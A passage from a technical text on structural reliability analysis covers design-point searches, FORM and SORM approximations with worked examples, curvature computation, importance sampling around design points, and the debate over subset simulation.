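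Their proof that the outward move finds the surface still assumes that g is continuous and strictly decreasing along the ray over an interval containing the zero. The method also needs many more runs. Twenty directions, with five runs along each, would already require 5,000 runs over 50 generations, so the method suits models that run in seconds rather than hours.

### What a gradient costs

The number of model runs per gradient often matters more than the number of steps. Forward differences change one input at a time and rerun the model, which takes n extra runs for n inputs. Central differences are more accurate but take 2n. For the pipeline's four inputs, Keshtegar and Miri's 33 iterations with central differences take at least 297 runs, several times the 45 in the table, although they also used a much tighter tolerance.

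Finite differences are also sensitive to numerical noise. The ChatGPT program changes each input by 0.00001. If the solver's error in g is 0.000001, the computed derivative can be off by up to 0.2, which may be enough to send the search the wrong way. A larger change reduces this error but gives the average slope over a longer stretch of a curved function.

Automatic differentiation avoids the choice by applying the chain rule to every operation in the program. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that computing a value and its gradient together takes significantly less than twice the work of computing the value alone. If that holds, a gradient with 200 inputs adds less work than one extra run, instead of requiring 200 extra runs. The saving depends on how the software computes the derivatives. Reverse-mode differentiation works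 backwards from the output and gets all of them in one pass, whereas methods that treat each input separately need more computation as inputs are added. Closed-source commercial programs may not offer automatic differentiation of either kind.

A third option is to search a faster approximation of the model. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies this to a soil slope whose strength varies from place to place and is described by 200 inputs. The researchers fitted three approximations to 500 solver runs and searched each with HL-RF. The first-order estimates of the failure probability were 0.107, 0.109 and 0.130, compared with 0.113 from 1,000 Monte Carlo runs. The fit was good partly because the logarithm of the slope's safety factor was nearly linear in the inputs.

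### Further design points

A search that converges has found a point where the distance is stationary, but another part of the surface may be just as close or closer. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, discusses the function g = β²/2 − u₁u₂, which has two design points at the same distance β. For β = 3, HL-RF reaches (2.12, 2.12) from (1, 1) and (−2.12, −2.12) from (−1, −1). The region around each point accounts for half of the failure probability, so an analyst who finds only one point and samples only there is likely to miss the other half. A search started at the origin fails because the gradient is zero there and the formula divides by zero.

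The usual remedy is to start the search from several points. Ansys' *First Order Reliability Method (FORM)* describes software that runs a separate local search from each start and can pick the starts from a preliminary Monte Carlo sample. It is encouraging if all the searches end at the same point, but they can all miss a small, distant failure region.

Der Kiureghian and Dakessian (1998), in *Multiple Design Points in First and Second-Order Reliability*, block off each design point u* they find by adding a smooth bump to g around it, then search again. The bump makes the surface bulge away from the origin near u*. It has the form s(r² − |u − u*|²)² within a radius r of u* and is zero outside. If the bump is too small, the next search may stop at its edge, at a point that is not a minimum of the original problem. Once the search finds no more points, the analyst removes the bumps and estimates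 the failure probability from the original g.

Hammond, Crespo and Montomoli use spheres instead in *Failure domain analysis using Sliced-Normal distributions* (2023). They treat everything inside a small sphere around the first point as safe and search again. If the new optimum lies on the sphere, they enlarge the sphere by a quarter and repeat until the optimum lies elsewhere. They stop when a new point has less than 1% of the first point's density. In u-space, with the first point at β = 3, the search would stop about 4.3 from the origin. A flat surface at that distance has less than 1% of the failure probability of one at 3, though many such points together could still matter.

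They found five design points in a two-input example in four seconds, and searched a seven-input problem with 15 failure conditions in 170 seconds. If every g is a polynomial, a different optimiser can guarantee that the search finds every design point in the region of interest. Ordinary gradient-based optimisers give no such guarantee, and a missed point makes the estimated failure probability too low. For piecewise-linear neural networks, mixed-integer programming can also give a guarantee.

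### When downhill is the wrong way

All the gradient searches assume that the slope of g indicates where failure lies. In *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023) state that g must decrease towards the failure point nearest the centre. They add that noise, jumps and outputs that record only "safe" or "failed" break this assumption. The gradient of a two-valued output is zero almost everywhere, so HL-RF cannot take a step. Their method uses only the safe-or-failed classification, but it is practical for at most eight inputs.

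Breitung shows that even a continuous g can mislead. One of his systems fails if either of its two components fails, and its g is the smaller of the two components' g values. The first component fails when u₁ reaches 4. Its g is 0.85 at the origin and falls slowly until u₁ = 3.5, then steeply. The second component fails when u₂ reaches 5. Its g is 2.3 at the origin and falls steeply until u₂ = 2, then slowly.

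Breitung used the example to criticize subset simulation, which approaches failure through a series of increasingly rare events and here moves toward the second component. HL-RF finds the right point, (4, 0), in two steps from the origin, but from (0, 1.6) it follows the second component and converges to (0, 5). There, g is zero and u is exactly perpendicular to the surface, yet the first-order estimate is 110 times smaller than at (4, 0).

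### Checking the point found

The first check is that g is close to zero compared with its value at the origin. The pipeline problem shows why the comparison is necessary. Keshtegar and Miri found β = 1.33 for it, and they say Liu and Der Kiureghian had reported 1.36. At both reported design points g is within 0.002 of zero, but 0.002 is about 3% of its value at the mean inputs, 0.065. The earlier point is close to the surface but is not the nearest point on it.

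The direction check detects such errors. The cosine of the angle between u and −∇g, which is −u·∇g/(|u||∇g|), should be 1. At the false answer of β = 2.31 in the two-point cycle, it is 0.5. The check needs an accurate gradient, so it is worth repeating with a different finite-difference step.

Neither check can rule out a closer point elsewhere, so several starting points are necessary. OpenTURNS's *Strong Maximum Test* adds a search that samples points on a sphere of radius slightly larger than β and looks for failures outside the cap cut off by the tangent plane at the design point. This works well with few inputs. If the sphere has radius 1.1β and a second flat boundary lies at distance β, about one random point in 7 falls beyond that boundary with two inputs, and one in 22 with three. With ten inputs it is about one in 19,000, so a few hundred samples without a failure would be very weak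 evidence that no such boundary exists.

Another check is to draw samples from a small ball around u*. If the surface is smooth there, about half of them should fail, and no failure should lie closer to the origin than u*, apart from numerical error. A very different proportion suggests a corner, a jump or a noisy solver. Barbato and colleagues also plot the surface in the planes where it bends most, which they say takes computation comparable to a second-order analysis.

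If the search used an approximation of the model, the analyst also has to run the original model at the point found. In the slope study, the safety factor should have been exactly 1 at the three design points. The original solver gave values from 0.994 to 1.014, and an independent finite-element program gave 0.983 to 0.998. A simpler engineering method limited to circular slip surfaces gave 1.03 to 1.04 and would have classed all three as safe.

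## Computing first- and second-order estimates

Once the search has found the design point, the first-order reliability method (FORM) estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β). The second-order method (SORM) multiplies this estimate by a correction that depends on the curvature of the limit-state surface at the design point.

### The tangent plane

At the design point g is zero, so close to it g(u) ≈ ∇g·(u − u*). The gradient there points in the opposite direction to α. Writing ∇g as −|∇g|α and u* as βα gives

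g(u) ≈ |∇g| (β − α·u).

The tangent is zero or negative when α·u, a standard normal variable, is at least β, which has probability Φ(−β).

The estimate is exact for a flat surface. Φ(−β) is too high if the whole surface bends away from the origin, because some safe points then lie beyond the tangent plane, and too low if the surface bends around the origin, because some failures then lie on the near side of the plane. No failure is closer to the origin than β, so p_f cannot exceed the probability that |u| is greater than β. For β = 3, this limit rises from 0.011 with two inputs to 0.53 with ten.

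### Breitung's correction

Fiessler, Neumann and Rackwitz studied quadratic approximations to the surface in 1979. The simple formula that most engineers know comes from Karl Breitung's *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals* (1984).

The derivation starts by rotating the coordinates, which leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged. Let v be the position along α, and let y₁ to y₍ₙ₋₁₎ be the positions along the principal directions, the perpendicular directions in which the surface has its principal curvatures κᵢ. Close to the design point the surface is then

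v = β + h, with h = ½ Σ κᵢyᵢ².

For a given sideways position y, failure occurs when v is at least β + h, which has probability Φ(−(β + h)). The overall failure probability is the average of this probability over all y.

Beyond the design point the normal density φ falls off very fast:

φ(β + t) = φ(β) e^(−βt − t²/2).

At β = 3 it drops to 35% of its value within a third of a unit. When β is large, nearly all the probability beyond the surface lies within a few multiples of 1/β, where t²/2 is negligible. Moving the surface outwards by a small distance h therefore reduces the probability beyond it by a factor of about e^(−βh), so Φ(−(β + h)) ≈ Φ(−β)e^(−βh). Since h is a sum with one term for each direction, the exponential splits into a product, and each direction contributes

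∫ (1/√(2π)) e^(−y²/2) e^(−βκy²/2) dy = (1 + βκ)^(−1/2).

Multiplying these together gives Breitung's formula:

p_f ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

For the rope whose diameter varies, β = 2.714 and βκ = 0.055. The correction lowers the estimate from 0.00333 to 0.00324, a change of less than 3%.

The sign convention for κ matters because sources differ. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) defines curvature with the opposite sign, so its factor is (1 − βκ)^(−1/2). With βκ = 0.6, an analyst who takes the curvature from one source and the formula from the other gets twice the estimate that the correct formula gives.

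The same results appear in large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) applies the theory to power grids, where the most probable failure point is called the "instanton". For normal inputs, the first-order formula is FORM with β = √(2I), where I is the theory's rate function evaluated at the instanton. The second-order formula contains SORM's product of curvature terms. For inputs that follow a mixture of normal distributions, the method computes a probability for each component and takes their weighted sum.

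### What "asymptotic" means

Breitung's formula becomes exact in the limit where β grows while the number of inputs and each product βκᵢ stay fixed. This corresponds to enlarging the limit-state surface about the origin without changing its shape, because doubling the surface's size doubles β and halves each curvature κᵢ.

With two inputs, a parabolic surface and βκ = 0.6, Breitung's formula is about 7% too high at β = 1.5, 2.3% too high at β = 3 and 0.6% too high at β = 6. FORM's error instead tends to 26%, because it leaves out the factor 1/√1.6, which does not depend on β. Breitung makes the general point that linear approximations can leave large relative errors where quadratic ones do not. The asymptotic result does not guarantee accuracy at a particular β, or when the number of inputs grows along with β.

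The formula is undefined if any κᵢ is −1/β or less, because 1 + βκᵢ is then zero or negative. A sphere of radius β around the origin has a curvature of −1/β. A surface that bends around the origin more tightly than this passes inside the sphere, so the supposed design point is not the nearest point to the origin and the search has to resume. At exactly −1/β, the surface matches the sphere to second order, so a quadratic approximation cannot determine whether the point is the nearest one.

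### A worked example and two refinements

Suppose there are two inputs and failure occurs when u₂ reaches 3 + 0.1u₁². The design point is (0, 3), so β = 3. The second derivative of 0.1u₁² is 0.2, so κ = 0.2 and βκ = 0.6. FORM gives Φ(−3) = 0.001350, and Breitung's formula gives 0.001350/√1.6 = 0.001067.

The exact failure probability is the average of Φ(−3 − 0.1u₁²) over a standard normal u₁. Numerical integration gives 0.001044, so FORM is 29% too high and Breitung's formula is 2.3% too high. Plain Monte Carlo would need almost ten million runs to reach a relative standard error of 1%.

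Most of the remaining error comes from the rate e^(−βh). The probability beyond β actually begins to fall at the rate φ(β)/Φ(−β), which is 3.283 at β = 3. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz put this rate into the formula in 1988:

p_f ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + κᵢφ(β)/Φ(−β))^(−1/2).

In the example this gives 0.001350/√1.657 = 0.001049, which is 0.5% too high.

Lars Tvedt added two terms to Breitung's formula for moderate values of β. Let B(s) stand for the product ∏ (1 + sκᵢ)^(−1/2), so that Breitung's estimate is Φ(−β)B(β). Tvedt's terms are

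A₂ = [βΦ(−β) − φ(β)] [B(β) − B(β + 1)]
A₃ = (β + 1) [βΦ(−β) − φ(β)] [B(β) − Re B(β + i)],

where i is the square root of −1 and Re takes the real part. In the example they are −0.0000173 and −0.0000070, and the total is 0.001043.

The ranking changes when the surface bends the other way. The right half of the table shows the results for u₂ = 3 − 0.1u₁², where β is still 3 but κ = −0.2.

| Method | u₂ = 3 + 0.1u₁² | Error | u₂ = 3 − 0.1u₁² | Error |
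|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORM | 0.001350 | +29% | 0.001350 | −36% |
| Breitung | 0.001067 | +2.3% | 0.002134 | +0.4% |
| Hohenbichler–Rackwitz | 0.001049 | +0.5% | 0.002304 | +8.4% |
| Tvedt | 0.001043 | −0.1% | 0.002192 | +3.1% |
| Numerical integration | 0.001044 | | 0.002126 | |

The logarithm of Φ(−x) is concave, so it lies below its tangent at β. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's formula uses that tangent, so it never gives less than the exact value for a parabolic surface. Breitung's formula replaces the tangent's rate of decrease with β, which is slightly smaller. The smaller rate adds to the overestimate for a surface that bends away from the origin, but offsets it for one that bends around the origin.

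The refinements also fail at less negative curvatures than Breitung's formula. According to OpenTURNS's *SORM*, Tvedt's formula requires every 1 + (β + 1)κᵢ to be positive, and Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's requires the same of every 1 + κᵢφ(β)/Φ(−β). At β = 3, every curvature must exceed −0.25 for Tvedt's formula, −0.305 for Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's, and −0.333 for Breitung's.

*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) suggests a different way to handle one or two inputs that cause most of the nonlinearity. The analyst fixes those inputs at a series of values, runs FORM on the others each time, and averages the results by numerical integration. In the example, fixing u₁ leaves a surface that is flat in u₂, so this method gives the exact answer.

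### Comparisons of the formulas

Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, compared the main formulas over a wide range of curvatures, numbers of inputs and values of β. One series of tests used surfaces that bend equally in every direction, because a one-dimensional integral then gives the exact probability. All the formulas worked well when the curvature was gentle or there were few inputs. On surfaces bending sharply away from the origin, Tvedt's formula and one identical to Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's were close to exact, but a series formula by Cai and Elishakoff had large errors. On surfaces bending sharply around the origin, Cai and Elishakoff's formula was close to exact and the other two had large errors.

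In one case from this series, with eight inputs, β = 2 and all seven curvatures equal to 0.2, the exact probability is 0.0052. FORM gives 0.0228, Breitung's formula 0.0070, Hohenbichler and Rackwitz's 0.0058, and Tvedt's 0.0048. Even Breitung's formula, the crudest of the three corrections, removes most of FORM's error, but the other two are still off by 6% to 13%.

Tvedt's correction terms can also become larger than the estimate they correct. With β = 2 and every curvature equal to 0.1, Zhao and Ono found that Tvedt's formula no longer gave a valid probability beyond about 30 inputs, and that Cai and Elishakoff's failed beyond 16. When a surface bent away from the origin in some directions and around it in others, every formula Zhao and Ono tested had significant errors, including their own.

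These errors are avoidable if the surface is quadratic. Tvedt derived an exact integral for paraboloids in 1988 and extended it to all quadratic surfaces in 1990. Later methods also start from the full quadratic, including the terms along α that the paraboloid leaves out. One of them, the second-order saddlepoint approximation, is accurate over a wide range of curvatures and values of β, though it requires solving an equation numerically. However, a full quadratic does not always fit the real surface better. It matches g more closely at the design point, but its extra terms can make the fit worse farther away.

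### Computing the curvatures

The curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g in u-space. The standard calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Hessian at the design point and divide it by |∇g|.
2. Construct a rotation matrix with α as its last row, and use it to express the Hessian in rotated coordinates.
3. Delete the last row and column, which belong to the direction of α.
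4. Find the eigenvalues of what remains. These are the n − 1 principal curvatures.

Dividing by |∇g| makes the curvatures independent of how the analyst wrote g. If g is twice as large everywhere, its gradient and Hessian both double, so the curvatures stay the same.

Breitung gives a version that uses a determinant instead of the rotation and eigenvalues, and applies it to g = β²/2 − u₁u₂, the function with two design points. At each point κ = 1/β, so the correction factor is 1/√2, and the two second-order estimates sum to √2 Φ(−β). For β = 3 this is 0.00191, compared with 0.00187 by numerical integration. The two first-order estimates sum to 0.00270, which is 45% too high.

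The matrix algebra takes almost no time, but finite differences need at least n(n + 1)/2 model runs beyond those for the gradient. This is 10 runs for four inputs, 210 for 20 and 20,100 for 200. At a minute per run, 20,100 runs would take two weeks. Second differences also amplify numerical noise. If the solver's error in g is 0.000001 and the step is 0.001, a computed second derivative can be wrong by up to 4. When |∇g| is 1, that error is 20 times the curvature in the worked example.

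Several methods avoid computing the full Hessian. A quasi-Newton update approximates it from gradients already computed in the search for the design point, so it needs no further runs. Zhao and Ono use only the sum of the curvatures, which equals the sum of the second derivatives along the n input axes, minus the second derivative along α, all divided by |∇g|. Central differences then take 2n + 2 runs, or 402 for 200 inputs. When every βκᵢ is small, the sum alone gives a good approximation, because Breitung's product is then approximately 1 − ½βΣκᵢ. If larger curvatures have opposite signs, their sum can be zero even though the correction is substantial.

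The largest curvatures can also be computed first. Because an HL-RF step multiplies a small sideways error by −βκ, the last steps of the search tend to line up with the direction in which the surface bends most. In *Efficient Algorithm for Second‐Order Reliability Analysis*, Der Kiureghian and De Stefano (1991) compute the curvatures one at a time and stop when the latest is small enough to ignore. They demonstrate the method on a finite-element model with 99 random variables. It works best when gradients take little computation.

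### Fitting a paraboloid to points on the surface

Second derivatives describe the surface's curvature only very close to the design point. Der Kiureghian, Lin and Hwang (1987), in *Second‐Order Reliability Approximations*, instead fit the paraboloid to points on the surface around the design point. This takes less computation than the full Hessian and is insensitive to noise in the surface, because the points are much further apart than finite-difference steps.

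If the surface is at distance v along α when the sideways position is y, the fitted curvature is 2(v − β)/y². In the worked example, the surface is at 3.1 when u₁ = 1, which gives 0.2 again. Fortuna's *Second-Order Reliability Methods*, the documentation of a reliability program written in Julia, describes choosing the points where the limit-state surface meets a cylinder whose axis runs along u*.

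The fit can use a different curvature on each side of the design point, which helps when the surface is not symmetric. Suppose the surface is flat for negative u₁ and follows 3 + 0.1u₁² for positive u₁. Its second derivative jumps from 0 to 0.2 at the design point, so a program that computes the Hessian may return either value or something in between. Fitting a separate half-parabola on each side gives a correction factor of 0.895, the average of 1 and 0.791. The estimate is then 0.00121, within about 1% of the exact value of 0.00120.

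### A check against simulation, and the missing error bar

The three first-order estimates for the soil slope in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* came from β = 1.23, 1.24 and 1.13. They range from 0.107 to 0.130, and all fall within the Monte Carlo simulation's 95% interval of 0.095 to 0.134.

This is good evidence against a large error, but the test could not have detected a small one. At β = 1.23, curvatures that sum to 0.15 or −0.15 would change the estimate by about 9% and still leave it inside the interval. Failure was also fairly common, at about one slope in nine.

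The researchers then studied a stronger soil, for which only one of 1,000 simulated slopes failed. Importance sampling with 300 solver runs gave a failure probability of 0.00091, with a 95% interval of 0.00065 to 0.0012. They also applied FORM to a linear approximation of the logarithm of the safety factor. Fitting the approximation to the 1,000 ordinary simulations gave a β of 2.96 and a failure probability of 0.0016, well above the interval. Adding the 300 runs concentrated near failure gave a β of 3.21 and a probability of 0.00067, just inside the interval. FORM is exact for a linear function of normal inputs, so the two estimates differ only because the approximation was fitted to different data.

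Neither first-order estimate came with an interval, because FORM and SORM do not provide one. The analyst can compute a Monte Carlo estimate's standard error from the same runs, whereas Φ(−β) is a single number derived from the geometry at one point. Vrouwenvelder lists three ways FORM can fail: the search may not converge, it may converge to a local minimum, or strong nonlinearity may make the estimate inaccurate. The analyst is sure to notice only the first of these failures.

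Analysts often use the gap between the first- and second-order estimates as a rough guide to the error. A wide gap is a reason to distrust FORM, but a narrow one means only that the surface is nearly flat at the point the search found. The second-order correction can also increase the error. For example, the limit-state function β²/2 − u₁u₂ has two design points. If the search finds only one of them at β = 3, FORM gives 0.00135 and SORM lowers this to 0.00095, while the true probability is 0.00187.

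## Importance sampling centred on the design point

Sampling around the design point supplies the error bar that FORM and SORM lack. It also accounts for the real shape of the limit-state surface, because every sample is a run of the model itself. The usual sampling density is a normal distribution in u-space with its mean at u* instead of the origin and the original variance of 1 in every direction. The procedure has five steps:

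1. Add u* to a vector of independent standard normal numbers to get a sample u.
2. Convert u to physical units and run the model.
3. If g ≤ 0, record the importance weight, which here is w(u) = exp(β²/2 − u*·u). If the sample is safe, record 0.
4. After N samples, take the average of the recorded values as the estimate of p_f.
5. Divide the average of the squared values by the square of the estimate, subtract 1, divide by N and take the square root. Report this coefficient of variation with the estimate.

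For the rope with β = 3, a sample exactly at the design point has a weight of e^(−4.5), or 0.0111. A failed sample one unit further out along α has a weight of e^(−7.5), or 0.00055. About half of the samples fail, and the average weight over all samples, counting safe ones as zero, is close to 0.00135.

The method developed during the 1980s. Shinozuka (1983), in *Basic Analysis of Structural Safety*, recommended Monte Carlo techniques as a practical way to estimate failure probabilities. He also proposed the failure point of maximum likelihood as an alternative to the design point, though the two coincide in u-space. Harbitz (1986), in *An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation*, restricted sampling to the region outside the sphere of radius β. That same year, Bourgund and Bucher wrote a manual at Innsbruck for the program ISPUD (Importance Sampling Procedure Using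 Design Points). Schuëller and Stix compared the available methods in 1987, and Melchers extended importance sampling to systems with several failure conditions in 1989.

ISPUD is still in commercial use. The version described in Ansys' *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)* works in physical units. It moves the means of the inputs to the design point and keeps their distribution types, variances and correlations.

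### How many samples it takes

For a flat surface, only the position v = α·u matters, and the weight is e^(β²/2 − βv). The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared weight under the sampling density. One factor of w turns the sampling density back into the original one, so this average is

∫ e^(β²/2 − βv) φ(v) dv = e^(β²) Φ(−2β),

where the integral runs from β to infinity. The number of samples for a coefficient of variation δ is therefore

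N = [e^(β²) Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)² − 1] / δ².

At β = 3, the numerator of the fraction is 8,103 × 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 7.99 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing by 0.00135² gives 4.39. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.1² then gives 339, the number of samples needed for a 10% error.

| β | Samples around u* for a 10% error | Plain Monte Carlo runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 339 | 74,000 |
| 4 | 451 | 3.2 million |
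| 5 | 568 | 350 million |

For large β the fraction is close to 1.25β, so each additional unit of β adds little more than a hundred samples. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, but it holds only for a flat surface. Finding the design point takes extra runs.

### Centre and spread

The design point is on the edge of the failure set, so it is a slightly odd place to centre a sampling density. In *Beyond the Design Point*, Broccardo and Royset show that for a flat surface the average failure lies further out, at a distance of φ(β)/Φ(−β) from the origin, or 3.28 when β = 3. Moving the centre there saves only about two samples in 339, while moving it to the best distance, 3.16, saves six.

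The spread of the sampling density matters more. Close to the design point, failures have a sideways variance of about 1/(1 + βκ), as the exponentials in Breitung's derivation imply. An analyst who has computed the curvatures can give the sampling density the same variance. The table shows the effect on a 10% error for the two parabolic surfaces from the comparison of second-order formulas, with β = 3.

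| Surface | Unit variance | Adjusted variance |
|---|---|---|
| u₂ = 3 + 0.1u₁² (bends away from the origin) | 390 | 350 |
| u₂ = 3 − 0.1u₁² (bends around the origin) | 1,010 | 330 |

Unit variance does badly on the second surface because many failures lie far to the side, where samples are few and have large weights. A density that is too narrow is even worse. On a flat surface, a sideways standard deviation of s multiplies the average squared weight by s²/√(2s² − 1) for each direction. This factor is only 1.05 at s = 1.2, but it grows without limit as s falls towards 1/√2 (about 0.71), and the variance is infinite at or below that value. If the curvatures are uncertain, it is safer to keep the standard deviation at 1 or slightly above.

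### Sampling outside the sphere

If u* really is the nearest failure point, everything inside the sphere of radius β is safe. Harbitz proposed sampling from the original density only outside the sphere, then multiplying the fraction of these samples that fail by the probability of being outside. With two inputs and β = 3, reaching a 10% error takes about 720 runs. With ten inputs, more than half of the original distribution lies outside the sphere, and the method needs 39,000 runs, which is hardly better than plain Monte Carlo.

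When the sampling density is centred on u*, the analyst can also record a zero for any sample inside the sphere without running the model. This avoids 43% of the runs with two inputs and 7% with ten. But if the true design point is closer to the origin than the one the search found, the sphere contains failures, and recording them as zeros makes the estimate too low, however many samples are drawn.

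### Sampling only the correction

FORM already gives the probability beyond the tangent plane, Φ(−β), so the analyst can use sampling to estimate only the difference in failure probability between the plane and the real surface. A sample counts as +w if it fails on the near side of the plane, −w if it is safe on the far side, and zero if the plane and the model give the same result. The average of these values is the correction to Φ(−β).

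On the surface that bends away from the origin, this reduces the number of samples needed from 390 to 235. On the other surface, the number falls only from 1,010 to 920, because the plane misses the distant failures with large weights. According to Abaqus' *Simple Importance Sampling*, the correction beats ordinary importance sampling only when the surface is nearly flat, the search has converged to a point on it and there are very few samples.

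Hohenbichler and Rackwitz (1988), in *Improvement of second-order reliability estimates by importance sampling*, started from SORM, which usually leaves a smaller error than FORM for sampling to correct. An additive correction like the one above requires the baseline to be the exact probability of the approximate failure set. Φ(−β) is exact for FORM's linear approximation, but Breitung's formula only approximates the probability of SORM's quadratic one, so its error would stay in the result.

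### When to stop

Programs usually stop sampling when the coefficient of variation falls below a threshold or the number of runs reaches a limit. OpenTURNS's *PostAnalyticalImportanceSampling* also accepts limits on the standard deviation and computing time. Relying on a threshold alone is risky. In an example from OpenTURNS's *Use the post-analytical importance sampling algorithm*, failure occurs when x₁² + x₂ exceeds 4, and the two normal inputs have a correlation of −0.6. Numerical integration gives a failure probability of about 0.058. Ordinary sampling around the design point stopped after 163 runs with an estimate of 0.0554 and a coefficient of variation of 9.9%. The version with a FORM baseline stopped after two runs with an estimate of 0.0457 and reported an error of zero.

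Both runs fell where the plane and the model give the same result, so both corrections were zero and so was their variance. The program therefore returned the FORM estimate unchanged, which was 22% too low. Requiring a minimum number of runs and of nonzero corrections prevents this.

An older OpenTURNS page, *Post analytical importance sampling*, shows 0.0288 for the same problem after 248 runs, with a coefficient of variation of 10%. This estimate is half the true value and about ten reported standard errors below it. A fault in the program seems likely, because chance can't plausibly explain the gap, and neither can a missed failure region, since the smaller of the two has a probability of only 0.012. The reported error did not reveal the fault. A useful first test of a newly written or installed program is a flat surface, where the answer is Φ(−β).

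### A wrong centre and a surface that wraps round

Suppose the surface is flat at β = 3 but the search stops at a point on it a distance d to the side of u*. The average squared weight grows by a factor of e^(d²). Reaching a 10% error then takes about 1,100 samples for d = 1 and 24,000 for d = 2, and beyond d = 2.3 plain Monte Carlo needs fewer. The mistake can't be detected from the share of failures, because about half of the samples still fail, but it can be detected from distances, because some failing samples are closer to the origin than the supposed design point. The search should start again from the closest of them.

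If failure occurs everywhere outside a circle of radius 3, the distances don't reveal a problem, because no failure is closer to the origin than the sampling centre. But nearly all of a thousand samples drawn around one point on the circle fall within 60° of it, so the estimate is typically about a third of the true probability, 0.0111. The weights do reveal the problem. On a flat surface, no failure can have a weight above e^(−β²/2), which is also 0.0111 here, so a larger weight means that the model fails on the near side of the tangent plane. Around the circle, the weight rises to about 1 at 60°, so a handful of samples dominate the average.

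### A region that no sample reaches

An analyst may miss a second failure region without seeing either warning. Suppose a part cracks if its temperature is at least 3 standard deviations above or below the mean. The failure probability is 0.0027, half from heat and half from cold. A search finds only the hot design point, and the analyst draws 1,000 samples around it.

The estimate will be close to 0.00135, with a reported coefficient of variation of 5.8% and a 95% interval of roughly 0.0012 to 0.0015. More samples would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The chance that any of the thousand samples reaches the cold region, 6 standard deviations from the centre, is about one in a million. If one did, its weight would be at least 730,000, and the estimated probability would jump above 700. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible runs, but a single run will almost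 certainly give the wrong value.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a theorem about sampling around only one of two dominating points, which is what large-deviations theory calls most probable failure points. One point is at γ and the other at −kγ, and samples are drawn only around γ. With high probability, the observed error is small even though the estimate settles well below the true failure probability. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) notes that the results look just like those for a smaller failure set.

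A missed region does not always matter. If the part tolerated cold down to 4 standard deviations, the missing probability would be 0.00003, or about 2% of the total, which is less than the sampling error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives conditions under which an analyst can safely leave out the design point of such a region. To apply them, the analyst needs a rough idea of the region's probability, which is hard to estimate if nobody has found the region.

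Ansys' *Importance Sampling Procedure Using the Design Points (ISPUD)* describes software that adds samples around the median as a precaution when the user supplies the centres. These samples are useful only for finding fairly probable regions. A hundred of them would find the cold region about one time in eight. When a search finds several regions, the program adds a sampling density for each.

### Subset simulation

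Some engineers would rather not search for design points at all. Their main alternative is subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001. It reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events, each inside the one before:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 samples from the original distribution and run the model on each.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest g, and make the highest g among them the new threshold.
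3. Start a Markov chain from each of these 100 samples. The chain makes small random moves and rejects any that would take g above the threshold. Together the chains bring the total back to 1,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 samples fail.
5. Multiply the share of failures in the last set by 0.1 for each threshold used.

For p_f = 0.00135, subset simulation takes two thresholds and about 2,800 runs. The coefficient of variation is at least 16%, and higher in practice because successive states of a chain are correlated. Sampling around a known design point is far more efficient, reaching 10% with 339 samples, but plain Monte Carlo would need about 30,000 runs to reach 16%. The chains also work with many inputs if they use a suitable rule for their moves. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) explains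 that the original Metropolis algorithm produces very highly correlated states when there are many inputs. The modified version decides on each input's move separately.

Supporters of subset simulation value how little it assumes. It needs only the value of g, not its gradients, and it doesn't need a single centre. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) presents it as a general tool and finds that it drastically outperforms plain Monte Carlo for rare events. *A subset multicanonical Monte Carlo method for simulating rare failure events* (2016) gives a supporting example with ten inputs, in which failure occurs outside a sphere of radius 8.66. The failure probability is 4.76 × 10⁻¹², and FORM underestimates it by a factor of two million. Every point on the sphere is a design point, so a normal density centred on one of them would be useless.

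### Breitung's objection

Breitung considers subset simulation's independence from design points an illusion. In *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021) he calls the method "a disguised importance sampling method" that looks for the neighbourhoods of design points by Monte Carlo. This view has some merit. The ideal sampling density is the original density restricted to the failure set, because every weight then equals p_f and the variance is zero. Nobody can use this density directly, since its formula contains p_f, the probability being estimated, but the last chains of subset simulation sample from it. When β is large and there are few inputs, most of those samples are near the design points.

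His more serious charge is that the method looks for the nearest failure by a local search. Breitung, in *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, gives an example with two inputs. Let s be the position along the diagonal u₁ = u₂ and t the position across it. The system fails if either of these is zero or less:

g₁ = 0.6 − 0.1s + 0.05t²
g₂ = 5 + s.

The design point is at s = −5, but g₁ also reaches zero at s = 6. Near the origin, g₁ is much smaller than the other condition, so the thresholds in subset simulation move the samples towards s = 6. The other condition becomes the smaller one only about 4 units out in the opposite direction, where fewer than one in 20,000 of the original samples fall. Subset simulation therefore ends at the wrong point and gives a failure probability several hundred times too low.

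In another test, Breitung applied the method fifty times to a function with four equally distant design points. It found all four in nine runs, three in 29, two in eleven and one in the remaining run. He expects missed points to cause underestimates, but they need not in this example. By symmetry, the conditional probabilities are the same around all four points, so samples near three of them give the right product, although the engineer would not learn about the fourth way to fail.

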